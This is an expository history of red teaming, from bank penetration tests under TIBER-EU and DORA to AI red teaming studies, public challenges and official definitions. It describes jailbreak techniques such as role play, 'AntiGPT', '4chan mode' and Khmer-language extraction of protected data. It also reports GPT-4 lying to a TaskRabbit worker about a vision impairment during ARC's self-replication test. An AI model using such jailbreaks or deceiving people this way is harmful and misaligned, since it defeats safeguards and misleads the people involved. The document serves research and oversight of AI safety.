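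If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. The testers then don't spend the whole twelve weeks on a strong outer defense, and the bank learns what an attacker could do once inside. But a team that captures the payments flag after receiving internal access has not shown that an outsider could do so without help. The testers therefore have to log each leg-up, and the control team may not hand over a flag or switch off security controls.

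If a member of the blue team catches the testers beyond any doubt, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the testers and the blue team can finish that scenario together. If the testers find a critical weakness, the bank can start repairing it without waiting for the final report.

When the attack ends, the head of the control team tells the blue team about the test. The red team has four weeks to write its report. The blue team then writes its own, matching its log entries to the attackers' actions, and must finish within ten weeks of the end of the attack. With both reports, the bank can compare what the attackers did with what its defenders saw.

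In the same ten weeks, the teams hold a replay, in which they go through each scenario step by step and discuss what each side did, what the attackers might have achieved with more time, and what could have stopped them. They then hold a "purple teaming" session, named for the mixture of red and blue, where they can explore attacks that the test could not include.

The bank draws on both sessions to write its repair plan, which is due within eight weeks after the test manager finishes assessing the reports. For each weakness, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed remedy, its priority, the expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. If the testers got in by calling the help desk, the bank might propose a new way of checking callers' identities and name the department that has to introduce it. After approving the plan and a summary of the test, the authority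 issues an attestation that the bank followed the procedure.

### The EU rules for financial firms

The Dutch central bank (DNB) has run tests under the TIBER framework since 2016 (DNB, 2025). The ECB and authorities across the EU later adopted the framework, and according to DNB it became the foundation for the tests that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires. DORA regulates how financial firms must protect and restore their computer systems.

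Under DORA, significant banks must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). Not every financial firm has to be tested. A supplementary regulation from February 2025 sets the criteria for choosing firms and covers scope, methods, internal testers, results and repairs. The ECB's 2025 guide for significant banks adds that the ECB may change how often a bank must be tested.

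TIBER-EU is a manual that authorities can choose to adopt. Euro area central banks revised it to match the new legal standards, as the ECB announced in *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025). A firm that completes a TIBER-EU test can therefore satisfy DORA if it also meets its authority's formal requirements.

Which authority is responsible depends on the firm. The ECB is responsible for significant banks, as Regulation Tomorrow explains in *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*, and national authorities handle others. For example, Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, excludes significant banks from its own rules in *TIBER-MT and DORA TLPT-MT National Implementation Document* (2025).

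Vendors' descriptions of these tests can be less exact than the rules. *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, by the compliance software company SureCloud, distinguishes the DORA test from an ordinary penetration test but gives its length as about six months from preparation to completion. On the ECB's schedule, the intelligence work, planning and attack take at least about 18 weeks, which would leave some two months for all the preparation, both reports, the replay and the repair plan. If the attack took the minimum twelve weeks and every other stage took the longest time on the schedule, the test would last about 15 months, plus the test manager's time to assess the reports.

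### Evidence that the tests improve security

Some security flaws in Multics were fixed promptly, but others lingered. One attack on the 645 led two MIT researchers, Michael Schroeder and Jerome Saltzer, to propose changes to the computer's hardware. Honeywell built them into its next Multics machine, the 6180, which checked programs' requests automatically. But in February 1974 Saltzer was still sending colleagues, including Schell, a list of verified flaws that MIT had not yet fixed on its own system (Saltzer, 1974, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*).

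Karger and Schell's test helped to improve Multics, which, after further changes, earned a high security rating, class B2, from the US government in the 1980s. They later judged that even the version they had broken into almost thirty years earlier was more secure than the systems in use in 2002.

Sandia's record of finding weaknesses in every system is good evidence that red teams can find them, but showing that the systems became safer would take a second test or a record of later attacks. Even a second test can mislead. A bank might take two months to detect the testers in one test and two days in another three years later. It may have improved, or it may have faced a clumsier team or an easier scenario. TIBER-EU tests are difficult to compare in this way because each uses fresh intelligence about current attackers.

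Comparing banks that run such tests with banks that do not would be no easier. The ECB designed TIBER-EU for important firms with mature computer systems, and these firms probably have better security than others to begin with. If they suffered fewer successful attacks, the tests might explain little of the difference.

The ECB says in one place that its tests provide a "comprehensive end-to-end understanding" of weaknesses, but in another that they are "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". The second description fits the method better, since the testers follow a few scenarios toward a few flags and can leave much of the bank untested.

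Banks keep the test reports confidential because criminals could use them, so outsiders cannot work out how often the same weaknesses recur. The authorities are better placed to do this, and the ECB asks them to analyze results across tests, identify common weaknesses and share the lessons in a suitable form. Readers could learn more about repairs if the authorities also reported how many of a bank's old findings were still open at its next test.

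An authority issues the attestation after approving the bank's repair plan, which may be well before the bank has carried out the repairs. A bank can therefore hold a valid attestation while the route to its payments system is still open. The ECB says only that the bank's supervisor "might follow up" on the results. A supervisor who does so can at least start from the plan, which lists completion dates and the departments responsible.

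## The term enters machine learning, 2018 to 2022

### Borrowing from computer security

When AI researchers took up red teaming around 2018, they meant roughly what computer security specialists meant by it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. It recommended that AI developers borrow good practices from fields with more experience of misuse, such as computer security. One of its examples was the extensive use of red teaming, and it took its definition of the term from computer security.

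Brundage and colleagues thought two areas especially suitable for red teaming. The first was computer security, where teams would use AI to attack and defend networks. Many of the AI-assisted attacks that people feared were still hypothetical, and an exercise could show how much skill they required. The second was adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from examples. An attacker might alter a picture slightly so that an image recognition system mislabels it, or slip bad examples into the data from which a system learns. Researchers had described many such weaknesses in theory, but Brundage and colleagues wrote that systematic testing of AI systems in real use had "only just begun".

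They left open whether the practice would transfer smoothly to AI. They asked what earlier red teams could teach AI developers, who should run the exercises, and whether a red team could find most of the serious flaws in an AI system or whether there were too many ways to attack it. They also asked how to get organizations to act on the findings, a problem the Defense Science Board had already found in military red teams. Another question, on which the threat model depends, was what skills it takes to undermine an AI system and how many people have them.

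Brundage and colleagues also broadened the security meaning slightly, because they wanted red teams to look for "safety issues" as well as security vulnerabilities. An AI system can be unsafe without an attacker, as when a medical program recommends the wrong dose to an honest doctor.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose first author was also Brundage, proposed ways for AI developers to back up their claims about safety, security and privacy. It defined a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system", often by people who adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. Including plans brought the definition closer to the military one. The report recommended that AI developers run such exercises and share their methods. It noted that a growing number of companies had red teams, but that few AI developers had expertise in threat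 modeling or adversarial machine learning.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed a professional community of AI red teamers from different companies. Small companies could then use a team they could not afford alone, although rivals would have to protect their secrets. The report also warned that if all the teams used similar methods, they could create "a false sense of security" where those methods fell short.

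The report also gave red teaming a public purpose. Outsiders might trust a laboratory's safety claims more if they knew it had a red team, but only to the extent that effective methods existed and the laboratory demonstrably used them.

### The first corporate AI red teams

Microsoft dates its AI Red Team to 2018. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes an operation in which team members with access to some of a machine-learning system's training data built a copy of the system. They then found sequences of requests that caused a denial of service, making the system unavailable to legitimate users. This was close to ordinary cyber red teaming because the damage was of a familiar kind, although machine learning gave the attackers a new way to cause it.

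Facebook's AI red team grew out of a 2018 "risk-a-thon" in which employees spent three days competing to find the most striking way to trip up the company's AI systems, according to Wired's *Facebook’s ‘Red Team’ Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020). One team confused the hate speech filters by using several languages in a single post. Another found that the filters on Instagram, which Facebook owns, missed banned pictures overlaid with patterns such as grids or dots, a trick people later used to spread pornography there in early 2019. Wired reported that Facebook had not considered the weakness an immediate priority when its employees found it, and that its engineers retrained the filter only after people had exploited it.

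The contest's organizer later led a team that did such work full time. The team's task was to make Facebook's filters harder to fool, according to RSA Conference's speaker profile *Stefan Hermanek*. Hermanek, the team's product manager, also led a meeting of AI red teamers from companies and universities, the kind of contact that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had recommended.

By 2021 Microsoft had a tool for this work, Counterfit, which it had developed from a collection of scripts for attacking particular AI models into a program that could attack many systems automatically. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Lets Orgs Test AI Systems* (2021), the company recommended using it with the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of threats to AI systems that MITRE and Microsoft had released in the style of ATT&CK. Microsoft's *Attack AI Systems in Machine Learning Evasion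 Competition* (2021) reported that 25 of 28 organizations in a survey lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems, though the sample was small and Microsoft was promoting its own tool.

These teams could say whom they were imitating and what the attacker wanted, such as disabling a service or posting banned pictures. In an interview reproduced by TGN's Newsletter, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's team, later said that a security mindset alone "may not be sufficient", because an AI system can also fail by producing offensive or ungrounded content. By early 2022, researchers working on language models were applying the term "red teaming" to that kind of failure.

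### A language model as the red team

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users provoked it into posting racist and sexual messages on Twitter. They did this only by talking to it, without breaking into any system. Researchers later paid people to provoke chatbots so that developers could correct such behavior before release. This was slow and expensive, and it found only the failures triggered by messages people thought to try.

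Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the work. Most of them were at the AI company DeepMind. Their target was a chatbot based on DeepMind's language model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The method has three steps:

1. A "red" language model writes test questions.
2. The target chatbot answers each question.
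3. A classifier, which is a program that sorts items into categories, estimates how likely each answer is to be offensive and flags the bad ones.

The red model was Gopher again, with a different prompt. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher that Perez and colleagues had trained on an earlier collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

They tried four ways of generating questions. In the simplest, called zero-shot generation, they gave the red model the heading "List of questions to ask someone:" followed by the number 1, and let it continue. They repeated this until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 percent.

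The other three methods built on these results. In few-shot generation, Perez and colleagues added five of the earlier questions to the list that the red model continued, favoring those that had drawn offensive answers. A question whose answer the classifier gave a 90% probability of being offensive was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose answer it gave 10%. In supervised learning, they trained the red model further on the questions that had drawn offensive answers. In reinforcement learning, they trained it to increase a reward that rose with the classifier's offensiveness rating of the chatbot's answer.

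Reinforcement learning produced the highest rate of offensive answers. Perez and colleagues used a penalty to keep the red model close to its starting point and its questions varied, and in the version with the weakest penalty, more than 40 percent of questions drew offensive answers. But 78 percent of the questions in that version contained the word "invisible", because the red model had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive answer. A high attack success rate can thus mean that a tester has found the same flaw thousands of times.

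With a stronger penalty, the red model's questions were about as varied as those paid people had written for the earlier collection, and about as good at drawing offensive answers. The people relied more on provocation. About 36 percent of their questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 percent for reinforcement learning and 2.3 percent for the zero-shot questions. The automated method was therefore useful for finding failures that weren't jailbreaks, where a harmless question drew an offensive answer. For example, when the red model asked the chatbot what it loved about the questioner, the chatbot replied that the questioner, unlike some humans, wasn't an idiot.

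Perez and colleagues looked for other harms by changing the red model's prompt or the test applied to the answers. They found that 1,709 of the answers to the half million questions repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. They generated another 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 of the answers contained one. Some of the numbers were real, including a hospital's, which the chatbot gave as its own. The chatbot's answers were also more offensive about some groups of people than others. The red model had generated the list of groups, which included gnomes and people who like brunch, so a person still had to check the results.

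The weakest part of the method is the classifier, since the search can find only what the classifier recognizes. A classifier for hate speech will miss misinformation. Classifiers can also raise false alarms. In an example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a chatbot politely told a questioner that cats cannot be friends with humans, and a classifier gave the reply an almost 99 percent probability of being toxic. For classifiers that raise many false alarms, Perez and colleagues recommended having other classifiers or people check what they flag. They presented the method as a complement to manual testing and cautioned that a clean result is evidence only about the kinds of question tested.

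Some of the failures showed how the chatbot could be repaired. A joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times in the training data, so DeepMind could delete it before training another model. Perez and colleagues called such repairs "blue teaming". In a cyber exercise, a blue team defends the system during the attack, but nobody was defending the chatbot while it was attacked. The researchers left training the chatbot on its failures to future work.

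### Paid workers as the red team

Anthropic's study appeared six months later, in August 2022. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who helped write it, had also contributed to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so at least some of the team knew the security meaning. But Ganguli and colleagues defined red teaming as probing a language model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. Their definition does not involve imitating an attacker.

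They recruited 324 workers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Those workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, so anyone who finished two sets in an hour earned at least $15. The other 17 came from the freelance site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. The instructions told workers to "make the AI behave badly", to be creative, to avoid obvious profanity and to keep to one topic per conversation. Workers wrote a short description of their plan before each conversation.

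Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about disturbing content, let them choose their own topics and encouraged them to take breaks. Most of the precautions protected the red team, whereas the rules of engagement in cyber red teaming mainly protect the organization under attack.

Each worker talked to a randomly assigned model without knowing which one it was. The models came in three sizes, with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, and four types:

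| Type of model | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Plain | The model saw one sample conversation, so that it would reply like an assistant |
| Prompted | The model saw 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 answers, and a scoring program passed on the two it rated least harmful |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Further training adjusted the prompted model to write answers that the scoring program rated highly |

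During the red teaming, workers picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn. Ganguli and colleagues used these choices to train the scoring program, which gives an answer a harmlessness score. They needed many examples, so 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks they collected were against the largest prompted model. They then used the program to build the rejection sampling and RLHF models and had workers attack those too.

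According to the harmlessness scores, larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, while size made little difference for the other three types. The evidence for the RLHF trend is weaker than it looks because those models had been trained to do well on the same score, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge, and the workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. The evidence that rejection sampling made models harder to attack is better, since those models were the hardest to attack according to both the scores and the workers. They often resisted attacks by giving evasive answers.

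The comparison between the plain and prompted models is a good argument for testing with people. In Anthropic's earlier tests with a fixed list of inputs, prompting models with the 14 sample conversations had made them less toxic. But the prompted models did no better than the plain ones against workers who could change their approach. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed inputs may have been less hostile.

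They also checked whether people agreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale from 0 to 4 that the attackers had used. To measure agreement, Ganguli and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

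Kappa between the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 or 4 counted as success and anything lower as failure, and to 0.55 when the attacker's rating was left out. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.49 means they agree about 75 percent of the time. On average, workers reported success in about 35 percent of attacks, but given this much disagreement, a different group might have reported a noticeably different figure. Ganguli and colleagues listed "What constitutes a successful red team attempt?" among the questions the field still had to answer. Researchers were still working on it four years later, in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026).

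The attacks also reflected who the workers were and how Anthropic paid them. About 50 people produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks. Most workers earned more by finishing more sets, and some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Others asked how to make a bomb or methamphetamine, and Anthropic did not know whether those workers could tell a working recipe from nonsense. The models' training data included some computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attack that asked for malicious code.

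In informal testing, a few Anthropic researchers who knew the model well found that an RLHF model would play a malevolent character if they asked it to, for example by entering "4chan mode", named after a website known for offensive posts. This was a jailbreak in the full sense, but the released attacks did not include it. OpenAI had chosen experts in particular fields to red team its image generator DALL·E 2, and Ganguli and colleagues considered asking outside specialists to test Anthropic's models in future.

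### What had changed by the end of 2022

The two studies differ greatly from the bank test in the ECB's framework. Feffer and colleagues later included both studies in their survey of AI red teaming.

| | Bank test under the ECB's framework | Perez and colleagues | Ganguli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The bank's live systems, staff and premises | A chatbot's answers | An AI assistant's answers |
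| Adversary | A type of attacker with stated goals and methods | A language model that writes questions | Paid workers typing whatever they choose |
| Success | Reaching a flag agreed in advance | A classifier's estimate that an answer is offensive | The worker's rating and a harmlessness score |
| Use of findings | A repair plan with dates and responsible departments | Suggested changes to the training data, prompt and filters | Data for training safer models |

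The change of target explains many of the other changes in red teaming. Testers of a chatbot cannot set a specific objective for every possible insult, because the range of possible harms is, as Ganguli and colleagues describe it, unknown and unbounded. Scoring lets testers rank thousands of answers, but the results depend on the person or system doing the scoring. Testing focused on the model also left out much of what surrounds it, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* later criticized AI red teaming for concentrating on flaws in individual models.

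Treating anyone who types as the adversary is fairly realistic for a public chatbot, since ordinary users provoked Tay. Crowd workers are a reasonable stand-in for those users but not for a determined specialist, who would spend more than half an hour on the job and would know whether the recipe worked. *STAR* (2024) describes red teaming as an umbrella term for adversarial probing, distinguished from ordinary use by the intention to elicit bad behavior. Both studies meet that definition, though neither emulates a particular attacker.

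Anthropic followed through on the findings by using them as training data and testing the resulting models again, but this works differently from a security repair. If an engineer corrects a faulty access check at a bank, testers can repeat the attack and see whether it still works. Training on thousands of attacks makes a whole class of harmful answers less likely, including answers to questions nobody has tried, but it does not guarantee that any particular answer is gone. Ganguli and colleagues still found many harmful answers from their safest models.

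Automation also let testers try many more attacks. The ECB requires at least three scenarios in a bank test, while Perez and colleagues tried half a million questions in one experiment. Later researchers extended the automated approach. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, describes an attacking system that generates its own rewards and trains over several steps.

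Anthropic also published the attacks it had collected, whereas banks keep their test reports confidential. Other researchers could check the analysis or use the data to build filters without paying to collect it themselves. The workers alone had cost at least $60,000. Someone could also use the data to train a more harmful model. Ganguli and colleagues judged that the benefits outweighed this risk, but regretted having to decide largely on their own, without shared norms for releasing such findings.

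Finally, both studies looked for harms that a break-in test would never find. A bank's red team has no reason to check whether the bank's software insults people or describes one religion more negatively than another. DeepMind's chatbot, for example, gave out a suicide hotline's number in the wrong context. This involved no intruder or stolen data, but enough misdirected calls could delay help for someone who needed it.

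## Public events and official definitions, 2023 to 2026

### Outside experts test GPT-4

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, a language model it had just finished training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks released with it in March 2023, counts more than 50 experts. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, gives the number as 41. The two counts may cover different groups, but neither document explains the difference.

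The experts came from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare, so they were better placed than Anthropic's crowd workers to judge technical answers. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the people it chose this way were highly educated and had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected the risks they looked for and how they interpreted what they found.

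The experts tested early versions of GPT-4, including one with few safety measures, and later versions with safeguards still in development. The early version let them see what the model could do before OpenAI trained it to refuse. OpenAI did not concentrate on the base model, which had learned only to predict text, because they found it hard to use.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. In one task, the model asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

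ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves. But it could not train them further for the task, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could work with longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the released version, with further training, before anyone could judge it reliably.

Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching chemistry papers, looking up molecules, planning changes to them and checking whether a supplier sold them. Starting from a harmless leukemia drug, this system found alternative chemicals for sale, and the tester ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognized the tester as a university researcher or made a mistake. The test is closer to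 cyber red teaming than most work on chatbots is, because it also covered the obstacles a buyer would face after getting the model's answer.

OpenAI used prompts from the testers, along with many from other sources, to train the model to refuse harmful requests. In one method, a classifier based on GPT-4 used written rules to classify each answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or a harmful answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering ones known to be safe. It also trained new classifiers to help detect misuse after release.

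According to the system card, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. That figure compares two different models and combines the effects of all the safety work, so it does not show how much the red teaming contributed. Some jailbreaks still worked. In one, the user told the model to add a second answer from "AntiGPT", a character who did the opposite of what the model would normally do. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, 2023, four days before release, although it had tested similar versions earlier.

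OpenAI took its definition of red teaming from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. In a footnote, OpenAI said it was working on clearer terms, especially "to avoid false assurances", but had kept "red team" for simplicity and because it had used the term with its collaborators.

### The 2023 challenge at DEF CON

OpenAI chose its experts and tested its models in private. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, promised the White House that employees and outsiders would red team their models. The following month, several of those companies let members of the public red team their models.

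The Generative Red Team Challenge ran for two and a half days in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. The AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organized it with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written on behalf of the White House, Mislove (2023) described it as the first public event of its kind.

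The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organizers' release on Business Wire. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, in random order. The organizers based the challenges on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles for protecting the public from harm by automated systems.

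A few challenges had a definite target, much like the flags in a bank test. In one, the participant had to extract a hidden credit card number from the model. In another, the model played a company's systems administrator, and the participant played an employee who had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. Participants in this challenge were not allowed to use prompt injection, which means writing input that overrides the developer's instructions to the model.

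Most of the others concerned errors or offensive content. Participants could win points by getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake, contradict itself, describe a place that doesn't exist, invent an American law, claim to be a licensed therapist or call one group of people less valuable than another. Some of these failures, such as arithmetic mistakes, also occur in ordinary use.

The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. The slides count each question and each answer as a message, so the average conversation of 9.4 messages had fewer than five exchanges. Participants chose what to work on, so the event produced much more evidence about some failures than others. They held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number but only 191 about "overcorrection", in which a clumsy attempt to be fair leads a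 model to treat a minority group and a majority group inconsistently.

### Scores and findings

Participants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had completed a challenge. Independent judges then reviewed the accepted submissions and awarded points. There were seven judges, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The winner, a Stanford student, scored 510 points with 21 accepted submissions out of 24.

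Participants made 6,384 submissions in total, of which 2,702 (42 percent) passed, although the slides give a pass rate of 45.39 percent. The slides give an average of 3.82 conversations per participant, but their totals work out to nearly eight. The organizers labeled these figures initial data.

The choice of denominator matters more than either slip. The success rate is 42 percent of submissions but about 15 percent of all 17,469 conversations. Neither figure measures the chance that an attack will work. People submitted only the conversations they believed had succeeded, which raises the 42 percent figure. They may also have used several conversations to practice for one challenge, which would lower the 15 percent figure.

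Participants found it much easier to make a chatbot produce errors than break its rules, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. Judges accepted 76 percent of the submissions for faulty math, 61 percent for invented geography and 45 percent for false legal information. Overall success rates therefore depend heavily on the share of challenges that ask for errors rather than forbidden content.

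Victor Storchan and four others wrote the organizers' final report. Some of them were from Cohere and Google, which had supplied models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the report's summary. The most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Asking for a story or role play worked. Speaking as an authority on a subject also worked, since models tended to agree even when the user was wrong.

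Storchan and colleagues concluded that people with no bad intentions could do the same by accident. Someone who mentions a preference or a personal detail to give context may get the answer they seem to want instead of the correct one. This finding supports including ordinary users in the tests, because a team that only imitated attackers might not have looked for it. They also found that the models did not make aggressive users more extreme. The answers were usually about as harmful as the questions, and in a few cases were calmer.

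The results are of little use for judging any one company's safeguards, because the dataset does not name the vendor behind each conversation and the models were not comparable. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with additional safety filters. Storchan and colleagues defended the mixture as typical of what users can get. That is fair for a survey of chatbots in general, but a company that wanted to fix its own product would need results for that product.

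### Outreach, criticism and delay

The organizers had aims besides finding flaws. In *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, the announcement of their talk at the convention, Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury said they had built the event to increase the number of people who know how to evaluate language models. SeedAI brought 220 students from 18 states, many from community colleges, and Black Tech Street, a Tulsa group, brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of the city's Greenwood district. Austin Carson, SeedAI's founder, argued that a small group of testers lacks the context of most people's lives.

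CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that one participant, Carlos Moreno, wanted to know how students in Oklahoma could use the chatbots to deal with conflicts over the teaching of history. A security team in California might not have thought of that test. About 2,500 people queued on the first day, but attendance does not show how much they learned about evaluating a model in 50 minutes.

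CyberScoop also described the event as showing how difficult it is to red team AI. In *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), researchers at Humane Intelligence, one of the organizers, warned that public red teaming could not replace other measures. For example, the challenge had covered only text, not images, audio or video.

Publication took longer than planned. In August 2023 the organizers promised first findings in October, a report on the results in February 2024 and the full dataset in August 2024. Press coverage of the report dates from early April 2024, almost eight months after the event. A public dataset with thousands of contributors needs more cleaning than a bank's confidential test report, which is due within weeks. The delay did little harm to the aim of teaching people about AI, but it matters more if the purpose was to fix the models. The report's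 summary suggests that companies use the data as a benchmark, but lists no fixes.

Public exercises continued in other forms. The 2024 event at DEF CON tried to simulate a realistic evaluation, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls it "less flashy and more procedural". *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) devotes a chapter to the history of these events.

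Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, used the format to examine languages and cultures that American testing tends to neglect. In late 2024, more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). In a second challenge, a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get protected information out of a model in English. A simple question about "special words" in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, worked at once, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). IMDA suggests that the model's training data included too little Khmer for it to treat "special words" as a possible synonym for "protected information". One case cannot show how common the problem is, but a developer testing only in English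 would miss this flaw.

### Four definitions

Officials and companies began to define AI red teaming soon after the 2023 event. In October of that year, the Frontier Model Forum described it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The forum contrasted this with red teaming in cybersecurity, which emulates realistic attacks.

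The forum's examples vary more than its definition suggests. When Microsoft tested GPT-4 for its search chatbot, Bing Chat, more than 20 of its specialists first explored the model without Microsoft's safeguards. More than 50 later tested the chatbot itself in weekly rounds and passed their results to the staff responsible for measuring and reducing the risks. Anthropic, which called red teaming AI "more art than science", began with threat models. Over six months in 2023, it spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who defined what would stop someone from causing biological harm and then tested whether a model could help overcome those barriers. Anthropic taught the experts how to jailbreak its models, so that refusals would not hide what information the models could provide.

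The forum also cited the automated tests by Perez and colleagues but exaggerated the result. It said that about 500,000 of their questions drew offensive answers. They asked roughly that many questions in total in their main experiment, and fewer than one in 25 drew an offensive answer.

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Much of the wording resembles the definition in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which OpenAI had quoted seven months earlier. But the order refers only to "an AI system", where the earlier definition covers "a plan, organization, or technical system". It also describes teams that adopt "adversarial methods" rather than testers who adopt an attacker's "mindset and methods". If the drafters worked from the earlier definition, they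 dropped the military practice of testing plans and the idea of thinking like an attacker.

The order also directed NIST to write guidelines, and NIST published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, as voluntary guidance in July 2024. The profile describes AI red teaming as an evolving practice in which people look for harmful behavior and stress-test safeguards. The testers can be experts, members of the public or both, and may work with AI tools.

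In November 2024 Spring and Bawa, two officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer systems, proposed another definition in *AI Red Teaming*. They defined AI red teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and classed it as a kind of software testing.

| | White House | Frontier Model Forum | NIST's profile | Spring and Bawa |
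|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities | Structured probing for harmful capabilities, outputs and threats | Exercises to find harmful behavior and stress safeguards | Evaluation of safety and security |
| Adversary | None; teams "most often" use adversarial methods | None for AI; realistic attackers for cybersecurity | None | None |
| Scope | Any system that operates wholly or partly using AI | AI systems and products, including data and infrastructure | A generative AI model or system | AI systems |
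| Independent team | Not required; often works with the developer | Not required | Not required | Required: a third party |
| Duty to act on findings | None in the definition; a separate duty to report results | None, though the process includes repairs and retests | None; the guidance is voluntary | None |

None of the four definitions requires testers to have a particular attacker in mind. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* describes the definition in Biden's order as broader than the usual security definitions because it did not require testers to attack anything. This breadth allows the definitions to cover failures that involve no attacker, though some critics consider them too vague to be useful.

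The definitions also differ on which exercises count. The forum treats the testing of Bing Chat as a model case, but Microsoft's own staff did the testing, so it does not meet CISA's requirement for a third party. An outside auditor's comparison of a chatbot with a written safety standard could meet CISA's definition, even if the auditor never attacked the chatbot.

Spring and Bawa chose this classification because they wanted AI evaluators to use what software testers had learned over four decades instead of building a separate system. They argued that AI isn't a special case, since other software can endanger people too, and cited the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. Like a harmful answer that a chatbot gives only occasionally, the machine's failures were hard to reproduce, because they depended on the order in which operations happened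 to run. This is a strong case for sharing methods, but it doesn't explain why red teaming should mean third-party evaluation in particular. Elsewhere in the post, Spring and Bawa list red teaming among CISA's ordinary security services.

### The reporting duty and its repeal

Biden's order required companies developing the most powerful models to report the results of their red team tests to the federal government, along with any measures they had taken in response. Until officials set other criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

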